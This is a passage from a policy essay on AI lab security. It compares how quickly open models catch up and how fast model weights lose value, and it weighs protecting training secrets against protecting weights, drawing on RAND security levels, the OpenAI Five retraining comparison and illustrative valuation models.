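The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean that developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known tests. If so, figures based on public benchmarks understate the gap. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. The lag can change quickly. Mozilla estimates that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so the gap would close if both trends continued.

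### How much cheaper it gets to catch up

Another approach is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) presents Scher's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum was falling. A weighted average of these estimates was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

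A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. The critic argued that both had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong.

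The estimates still vary widely, from yearly falls of about 2-fold to 30,000-fold depending on the capability level, and some are based on only two models. Later models may also have been tuned more closely to the benchmarks. But Scher and the critic agreed that the older estimate of 3-fold a year was too low for catching up, and both thought a fall of about 13-fold over the following year was plausible for one capability level.

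Followers have advantages that the first company lacked. They know that the result is possible, and they can train on the leading model's outputs. They may also have better chips or software that don't change the FLOP count but let them run more experiments. The compute needed to catch up could therefore fall very quickly even if followers never learned the leader's methods.

### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in knowledge

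Suppose two companies know the same techniques, but one has a quarter of the other's training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, it falls fourfold in six months, so the smaller company reaches the larger one's present level in that time if neither budget changes. At 60-fold a year, it takes about four months. A difference in compute alone can therefore produce lags as long as many of those in the table.

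Conversely, at the 16-fold rate, a company six months behind in its methods could hide the difference by using four times as much compute. Chinese developers' limited access to chips probably makes their gap in capability larger than their gap in knowledge. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was export controls on advanced chips and had never been money.

The time between two public releases can also understate how long a technique was exclusive. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leading company might have used a technique internally for months before releasing a model that benefits from it.

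Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 64 days, but the short lag is little evidence of how Moonshot did it. Anthropic has not published the recipe for its model, and Moonshot may have found the same techniques, used different ones or learned partly from other models' outputs. Moonshot probably had most of the know-how it needed before Fable 5.1 came out, because two months is very little time to work out how a new model was trained and build a competitor.

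A company can also fall behind because it worked on something else. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by August 2026, Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies. Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed delays to the next large model on the company not prioritizing coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was concentrating on search and chat.

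By then, DeepSeek had published a way to improve reasoning with automatically checked rewards, and Google had plenty of chips. Google's rivals may have had better private methods for training coding agents that the engineers might not have known about. But if the engineers' account is right, Google fell behind largely because it started late on a kind of training whose basic idea was already public.

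## How quickly do weights lose their value, and can they outlast their generation?

A trained model loses most of its market value within a year or two, because newer models do the same work for much less money. But even after customers switch to newer models, the developer can use the old weights as the starting point for later ones.

### The falling price of a given score

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which Epoch AI tracks, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

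*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the trend from 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. It fell fastest just after a model first reached that score, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive.

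| Stage | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score newly reached | 66% | 75-fold | 2 months |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 3 months |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | 5 months |

Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model to keep up with newer ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, entirely because new models offered more capability for similar prices. Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini came onto the market. Old weights therefore tend to lose value suddenly, when someone releases a better model.

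Zhu's 40% fall is far smaller than Epoch AI's 13-fold one, partly because the two studies measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu estimates the price per token across all models on sale. Zhu's estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59% a year. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026, and could not establish that completed tasks had become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and three co-authors, reports a figure between the two, a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the price of a given benchmark performance.

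Suppose a company charges 30 cents for a task, and a thief can run its stolen model for 10 cents. If the price of the same result falls 13-fold a year, it reaches 10 cents after about five months. After that, buying the service costs less than running the stolen model. At the 75-fold rate for a newly reached score, this takes about three months.

Selling access to the stolen model probably wouldn't be profitable for long either. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it has fewer chips and smaller economies of scale.

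### When companies retire models

Anthropic and OpenAI usually withdraw models one to two and a half years after release. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's developer documentation. The starting dates come from the models' identifiers and can be slightly earlier than the public release.

| Model | Date in identifier | Withdrawal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
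| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |

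These intervals are longer than the time a model spends as a leading product, because customers need time to move their software to a replacement. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model, and Anthropic at least 60 days.

Anthropic retires models to free chips for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. The company preserves the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Old models evidently still have some users, but too few to justify the chips they run on.

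### What an old model can still do

A retired model can still do everything it could do at release. Its value to a thief depends on what the thief plans to do with it.

For ordinary work, such as summarising documents, a cheaper model soon makes the stolen one pointless. But a thief may want a model for something that commercial services refuse to do. Banerjee points out that someone with the weights could train away the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or to help develop biological weapons. If the task doesn't get harder, the model will be as useful for it in three years as it is today. Hacking is different because defenders with newer models may already have fixed the flaws that the old one could find.

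Open-weight models also make stolen weights less valuable for forbidden purposes, since anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards too. Open-weight models trail the best proprietary models by roughly two to ten months, depending on the measure. After that lag, a thief could usually download a model comparable to the stolen one.

The most valuable weights to steal may be those of a model not yet released. Banerjee's example is a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A thief could use it to speed up its own research while no comparable model was on sale. That advantage would shrink once others could use an equally good model.

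### Several flagship models from one base

So far, these losses concern the finished model as a product. Its developer can also train the weights further.

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. By their account, post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models. During the same period, though, Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs.

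Kourabi and Patel give no source for the claim about GPT-4o. Kaplan's loss figures are consistent with the claim for o1 and o3, whose pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but repeating a pretraining run with a similar recipe would also produce a similar loss. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker. OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off and September 2024 as GPT-5's, so if the two share a base, OpenAI must have trained that base further on newer text.

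OpenAI did pretrain a larger model, GPT-4.5, in this period and released it in February 2025. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July but kept selling GPT-4o. Newer weights can therefore lose their commercial value before older ones, especially if they cost more to run.

Kourabi and Patel added that OpenAI had since fixed its problems with pretraining, which suggests that it would build later models on new base models. Outsiders have little firm evidence of which later models it built this way. DeepSeek's record is clearer. It built a year of updates on V3's weights, then pretrained V4 and V4.1-Flash from scratch.

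If the account of GPT-4o is right, a thief who took its base weights in mid-2024 would have had the starting point for more than a year of OpenAI's leading models. To build anything like o1, the thief would also have needed a way to train the base to reason. The base became more useful when OpenAI discovered such a method, even though the weights had not changed. Old weights and new know-how can therefore increase each other's value.

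### Updating and enlarging a trained model

Developers can extend the life of a base model through continued pretraining. They resume next-token training from the existing weights rather than random ones, using newer text, longer documents or a modified design. The main danger is that the model loses some of what it learned earlier, so developers often include some of the older data.

DeepSeek used this method to add sparse attention to V3.2. It first froze the existing model and used about 2 billion tokens to train only the new indexer, which learned to pick out the tokens that the model's attention already relied on. DeepSeek then switched the model to sparse attention and trained all its weights. Together, the two steps used about 6% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining.

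A developer can also turn a dense model into a larger mixture-of-experts model. It copies the dense model's feed-forward network F several times and adds a new router. Each copy becomes an expert. If the router gives the chosen experts weights g₁, g₂ and so on that add up to 1, the layer's output is

g₁·F(x) + g₂·F(x) + … = F(x).

The enlarged model therefore behaves exactly like the old one at first. Further training makes the copies diverge and lets them specialise.

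In 2024, the Chinese company Kunlun used this approach to build Skywork-MoE, expanding a dense model with 13 billion parameters into one with 146 billion, of which 22 billion are active for each token. Kunlun's researchers concluded that the choice between expanding an old model and starting again depends on how good the old model is and how much training the new one will get. The old weights provide a useful head start when training is short, but a model started from scratch catches up if it is trained for long enough, and its experts don't have to begin as identical copies.

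### OpenAI Five: old weights against a fresh start

OpenAI ran an unusually direct comparison between keeping old weights and training new ones from scratch with the finished recipe. In 2018 and 2019, it trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The network had about 159 million parameters, most of them in an LSTM, and learned mainly by playing against itself. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

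*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a ten-month project that went through an important change about every two weeks. Engineers revised the network or its training, or let it use more of the game's features. Valve, which publishes Dota 2, also changed the game. Training a new network after every change would have been far too slow and expensive.

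The team instead edited the existing network, a process it called surgery. The edited network had to fit the new inputs and outputs while playing as well as before. In the simplest case, this means that for every observation o of the game,

π_new(o) = π_old(o),

where π is the set of probabilities that the network gives to its possible actions. For example, engineers can add an input without changing the network's behaviour by giving it a starting weight of zero. Training can then adjust that weight. An expanded mixture-of-experts model satisfies the same condition at the start.

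OpenAI's engineers performed more than twenty surgeries, along with many failed attempts. Surgery let them switch to a new version of the game only eight days before the match against OG.

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch using only the final version of the game, the network design and the code. They measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOPs.

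| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One set of weights, edited more than twenty times | New weights, final recipe throughout |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Compute in FLOPs | About 6.7×10²² | About 1.3×10²² |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun became a better player than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower standard. Its weights had preserved its skill through many changes, but they seem to have eventually limited its improvement.

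OpenAI could not have saved the difference by training Rerun first, because it learned the final recipe by training OpenAI Five. Keeping the old weights also saved compute while the recipe was changing. Restarting after each of twenty major changes, with as much compute as Rerun each time, would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, almost four times as much as OpenAI Five. The team would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart.

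Someone who stole the final weights in April 2019 would have had a champion immediately, but would soon have needed to update it for new versions of the game, and the tools for doing that were part of OpenAI's know-how. With the recipe instead, a thief would have needed about 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, but could have trained a stronger player and reused much of the recipe for later versions.

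The fivefold difference in compute reflects more than the recipe's value, because OpenAI Five spent part of its training on older versions of the game and on settings that the team later abandoned. The comparison also involves only one run of each kind.

The OpenAI Five result is an even rougher guide to language models. A Dota network generates new training data by playing, so a fresh network can relearn everything the old one learned. Much of what a language model learns comes from trillions of tokens of text, and a new base model has to learn it all again. A new flagship is also often larger than the last one or trained on more text, so starting again may cost much more than the original run. OpenAI could judge its Dota networks by whether they won, but a language model has to keep many different skills. OpenAI Five shows that old weights can limit a successor, but it doesn't show how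 often or how soon this happens with language models.

### What weights reveal about the recipe

Stolen weights can also reveal some of the innovations that a company used to create or improve them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

The architecture is the easiest part to read from a weight file, which normally stores each matrix with a name and dimensions. An engineer can use these to count a model's layers and experts and see how far its attention compresses each token. In DeepSeek's models, the file also contains the biases that balance the load between experts. An optimiser can leave subtler traces. Moonshot found that Muon spread the strength of weight matrices more evenly across independent directions than AdamW did.

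In a self-described "hastily written" post, Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". They hold no readable record of how the developer filtered its data, which experiments failed or how it built its reinforcement-learning tasks. A thief could copy some of the model's skills by training another model on its outputs, but wouldn't learn how the developer produced them.

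An important exception could be a model trained on its company's own research documents. Banerjee suggests that a thief might extract the secrets in them by questioning the model. A reader of the post doubted that developers include such documents in their training data. Companies that want models to help with their research have a reason to include them, but they could instead let a model look up the documents as needed, which would keep the contents out of the weights.

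An architectural secret is therefore only as safe as the least secure weights among the models that use it. For this reason, RAND's security levels for insights start with adequate protection of the underlying models and add measures for code, documents and staff.

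## Should secrets be protected as lasting assets and weights as short-lived ones?

Security costs AI companies money and often slows their research, so they have to choose what to protect most. Some people would prioritize training secrets, because current methods will shape future models. Others would prioritize weights, because a company can secure a file more easily than an idea.

### The case for putting secrets first

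In 2024, a former OpenAI researcher argued that companies needed to protect training secrets years before they needed to protect weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not have helped China much. But companies were already working on methods for far more powerful systems, such as large-scale reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If those methods leaked, even perfect protection of the later systems' weights would come too late.

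The author expected American companies to gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute if they kept their methods secret, and warned that key breakthroughs would otherwise leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The author also expected weights to become critical once models could do AI research.

The forecast was right that reinforcement learning would bring the next advance, in the form of reasoning models. But DeepSeek published a working method within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. If DeepSeek developed that method itself, better security at OpenAI would have gained little time. The author also expected open models to fall far behind once leading companies stopped publishing, yet they still trail by only months. Outsiders can't rule out that leaks partly explain the short lag.

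Security at AI labs has improved since 2024, when thousands of people reportedly had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Constantin (2026), summarising a Financial Times investigation in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI now has separate areas with different access rules and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic monitors its staff for insider risks and says people have applied for jobs there under false identities.

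Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hiring rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. These employees can protect weights as well as know-how, so the figures don't show which the companies value more. In autumn 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. Such a device can pick up an explanation of how to train a model, but not a file of weights.

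The author thought companies would need government help against the most capable spies. The US government has since disbanded a strike force against technology theft, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The Times found that Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors also pose a threat. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. A lawsuit may deter leaks, but US law lets a rival use a method it discovered independently.

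The author's reasoning now also supports protecting weights, because models are probably already speeding up AI research and a thief could use a stolen model to find new methods.

### The case for putting weights first

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues the opposite in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He says that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, but that protecting the most capable models' weights is a realistic goal.

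Weights are easier to protect than training secrets partly because the files are large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. If a data centre let out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy the model over that connection. By then, the cost of matching the model's performance would have fallen to about a quarter, at the average rate Epoch AI found. A 2,000-word description of the training recipe takes up about 12 kilobytes and could get out at the same rate in about a tenth of a second.

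Few people need the weights file, either. Customers and most researchers can send questions to a model, or even fine-tune it, without being able to copy its weights. Brundage suggests requiring several people to approve any transfer of weights, allowing only certain kinds of data through the cables, and guarding the building. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites already protect their most valuable cryptographic keys in a similar way, and billions of people rely on those keys every day.

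Know-how is harder to contain, because it spreads through conversation and staff moves. Brundage adds that dividing up information leaves fewer people able to work on each problem. When Brundage was writing in early 2025, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that slowed down by 50% to protect such a short lead could lose it. Requiring security clearances would also exclude many of the non-citizens American companies depend on.

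The 2024 argument included a response to some of this. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could reveal enough in an hour to destroy it. Many people in an AI company may need to know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but perhaps only dozens need the details that make it work. The company could vet and monitor that group closely.

Brundage accepts that some secrets are worth protecting for a time, but argues that they matter only when someone uses them on computing hardware, which is easier to control than ideas. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic progress public while monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs weakens the argument for relying on hardware controls, because it suggests that clusters small enough to escape monitoring could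 also exploit that progress. Someone replied that the risk depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that new methods in 2026 had cut the compute needed for a given model about threefold. The less compute a leading model needs, the more a leaked method helps someone with few chips.

Protecting weights also protects the architecture they reveal. But Banerjee points out that an attacker who can steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its algorithmic secrets too.

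### What stronger secrecy involves

In their work for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect an insight from attackers of different strengths, but they don't say which assets a company should prioritise. They define five security levels and, from the second upwards, rely increasingly on compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them.

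| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the company divides its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | No formal division |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Software enforces access lists and logs transfers between groups |
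| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year and up to $10 million | Each group has its own encryption keys |
| 5 | 1,000 leading experts with state support, several years and up to $1 billion | Each group has its own secure site, staff and suppliers |

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper method for training models. A researcher on its data team wants to know how well the method works with different kinds of text, to decide which data to collect next.

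At level 1, the researcher can open the other team's files and read the whole recipe. At level 2, the other team's leader summarizes it for the researcher. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques, and the monitoring software flags the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient if it leaks. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator handles the request, and the answer comes back on a storage device that two people must handle together.

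Each step limits what a successful spy can learn, but also what honest researchers can learn. Summaries are a particular problem when two parts of a recipe interact unexpectedly. For example, Fang and colleagues found that repeating strictly filtered text worked well only with stronger weight decay. If one team knew only about the filter and another only about weight decay, both might conclude that the filter was bad. Yet RAND suggests, as one example, separating architecture design from data processing.

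Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and withdrawing access when people leave. At level 3, employees begin to notice the restrictions. Level 4 sets strict rules on foreign travel and requires employees to report certain personal relationships, and level 5 bans remote work on protected insights. Some of the necessary buildings and vetting systems take years to set up, so a company that waits until it has a secret worth this much protection may not have them ready in time.

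RAND's experts largely agreed that strong security was necessary against capable states and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost for particular companies. A company can protect some assets more than others. RAND gives the example of a company that uses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

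### An illustrative model of a secret's value

The invented numbers below show what determines the value of a secret. Suppose an insight gives a 1.5× gain in compute efficiency. From one model generation to the next, it has a probability p of remaining useful and a probability q of remaining exclusive. If these are independent, the insight still gives its owner an advantage after k generations with probability (pq)ᵏ. Adding up the expected advantage over all generations on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added, gives

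log 1.5 × (1 + pq + (pq)² + …) = log 1.5/(1 − pq).

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the sum in brackets is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, so the secret is worth about as much as 1.7 generations of certain, exclusive use. If q is 0.9 instead, it is worth about 3.6 generations. The table shows other combinations.

| Chance of staying useful | Exclusivity 0.5 | Exclusivity 0.7 | Exclusivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
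| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

If exclusivity is 0.5, even a technique that stayed useful forever would be worth only two generations of advantage. RAND's generative advantage depends on techniques remaining useful, but lasting usefulness adds little if rivals soon have the techniques too. A company also gains little by keeping a technique secret for years if it will soon be obsolete.

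The 2024 case for protecting secrets early faces the same problem. A secret found two generations before a critical model has a probability of (pq)² of still giving an advantage when that model arrives. If p is 0.8, that probability is 16% when exclusivity (q) is 0.5 and 52% when it is 0.9. Protecting the secret early makes the most sense when rivals are unlikely to find it themselves.

The totals also depend on whether the logarithmic gain stays constant. If it grows by a fifth each generation because the technique works better on larger models, the totals rise from 1.7 to 1.9 generations and from 3.6 to 7.4. If it shrinks by a fifth each generation, they fall to 1.5 and 2.4. The length of a generation matters too, because rivals keep working between releases. If rivals have an even chance of finding a secret every six months, q is 0.5 for generations that last six months and 0.25 for those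 that last a year.

An insight that lasts longer than weights isn't necessarily worth more. Suppose a thief whose methods need four times as much compute as the leader's steals the leader's finished model. On the same scale, closing that fourfold gap for one generation is worth log 4/log 1.5, or about 3.4 generations of the 1.5× insight. That is almost as much as the insight is worth to its owner when exclusivity is 0.9, and it doesn't count the cost of training the model, which the thief also avoids.

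### The time a thief saves

A rival that steals a technique benefits from the theft only until it would have learned the technique anyway. Suppose a technique will be useful for six model generations, and the rival would discover it or read about it after two. Stealing it now gives the rival two extra generations of use, because it would have had the technique for the other four without stealing it.

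To estimate the benefit to a particular thief, we should set q to the chance that the thief would still lack the technique in the next generation without stealing it. That chance might be 0.5 for a leading competitor and 0.9 for a much weaker developer. The weaker developer would save more time but might lack the chips or engineers to make full use of the technique.

This also limits what better security can achieve, because security can prevent leaks but can't stop rivals from doing their own research. For example, two secrets might have the same exclusivity for different reasons, with p again at 0.8.

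| | Easy to rediscover | Hard to rediscover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that rivals find it themselves, per generation | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that it leaks, per generation | 17% | 47% |
| Chance that it stays exclusive | 50% | 50% |
| Value with current security, in generations | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Value if security stopped every leak | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Slowdown that would cancel the benefit | 13% | 60% |

The last row assumes that a company whose research slows by 13% finds 13% fewer such insights. For secrets that are easy to rediscover, that slowdown would then cancel all the benefit of perfect security.

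According to the 2024 argument, a 10% slowdown is well worth accepting for the country as a whole, because keeping 90% of American progress exclusive is better than keeping none of it exclusive. Perfect security would barely justify that slowdown if secrets are easy to rediscover, but it could in principle justify even Brundage's 50% slowdown if they are hard to rediscover. But no company can stop every leak, and researchers frustrated by the restrictions might leave and take what they know to a competitor.

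### Records of failed experiments

Companies also learn from ideas that don't work. When RAND's researchers sorted the comments from their expert workshop, they counted knowledge of what doesn't work as part of an insight.

Suppose a team has 20 equally promising ideas, only one of which works. If it tests them in random order, it needs 10.5 tests on average to find that one. If a stolen list rules out 15 of them, it needs only three. The list gives the thief no efficiency gain until it finds the working idea, but it cuts the average number of tests by more than two-thirds.

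Failed experiments can account for much of the cost of a discovery. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for V3's final training run, excluding earlier research and tests. RAND cites analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware also served other purposes, so the difference doesn't measure spending on failed research, but the final run clearly cost far less than the whole programme.

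Records of failed experiments could stay exclusive longer than successful techniques, though no study has measured how long. Rivals can't learn about failures from a product, and companies have little reason to publish them. A competitor would usually have to repeat the experiments to learn what failed, which is especially expensive when an idea fails only on very large models.

Knowledge of what failed can also go out of date. Training for reasoning would probably have looked useless on GPT-2, and poor tuning long made plain gradient descent look unsuitable for Transformers. A useful record of a failure therefore has to include the model size, data and settings. Someone who stole only a list of failed ideas might reject one that would work on a larger model.

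A company can keep the detailed records in a central database, which makes them easier to protect than most know-how, but it can't stop people from remembering the main lessons. A researcher who changes jobs can steer a new employer away from a dead end without describing any technique, and the former employer would struggle to prove it.

### Which secrets merit long protection

Long protection here means restricting access for several model generations, with a review at each one. Short protection lasts until the model's release or, at most, the next generation. "None" means only ordinary company security and whatever already protects the model's weights.

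The table applies the model to the earlier evidence. Its entries are judgements, and most of that evidence comes from techniques that companies chose to publish.

| Kind of secret | How long it is likely to help | How rivals could get it | Special protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for scaling up models and their settings | Several generations, with corrections | Expensive large experiments | Long |
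| Procedures for filtering and mixing data | Several generations, with new settings each time | Their own experiments; finished models reveal little | Long |
| Reinforcement-learning software and recipes for long runs | Several generations, with additions | Hiring staff, or expensive long runs | Long |
| Detailed records of failed experiments | Uncertain, but possibly many years | Repeating the experiments | Long |
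| Architecture | One generation for some parts, many for others | Reading the weights | Short |
| Finished datasets and training tasks | One or two generations | Stealing the files or making their own | Short |
| Settings for one model | One generation | Tuning their own model | None |
| Basic ideas that a product reveals | Many generations | Using the product | None after release |

Scaling rules are among the easiest secrets to leak, because the formula may fit on one line. The measurements behind it are larger and easier to secure, and the company will need them again when it corrects the rule. A thief with only the formula might not know the size at which it stops working, as the 2020 scaling rule did.

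There is a stronger case for protecting data procedures, because companies usually keep them private even when they publish their weights. The percentages in a particular data mixture need less protection, since they soon go out of date. Once a company has released the model, it can relax restrictions on those numbers and still protect the method that produced them.

Reinforcement-learning recipes are harder to judge. A company's experience with long runs is expensive to repeat, but the company could suddenly lose that advantage if another developer published equivalent results, as Khatri and colleagues published theirs. The company should therefore review its restrictions whenever a major paper appears, rather than waiting for its next model.

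How long a company should keep an architecture secret depends on how it releases its models. DeepSeek makes its architecture public when it publishes the weights, so secrecy after that would achieve nothing. A company that keeps its weights private can hide its architecture for longer, but it gains little from hiding an attention method that it will soon replace. It may do better to focus on protecting the weights, which also contain the design.

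Finished datasets, like weights, are large files that few people need to copy. A company can store them centrally without hindering its research much, so strong protection makes sense even though they soon need replacing. An old crawl of the web may be worth protecting for longer if rivals can no longer collect an equivalent.

RAND suggests drawing tighter boundaries around techniques that transfer easily to other models or have a long shelf life. This is harder when researchers also need to combine those techniques with other teams' work. In these cases, a company could let a small mixed group see both the data methods and the training recipe in full, and restrict access for everyone else. A member who betrayed the company would expose more of its know-how, but the group could still notice when a change to the data made a different training setting work better.
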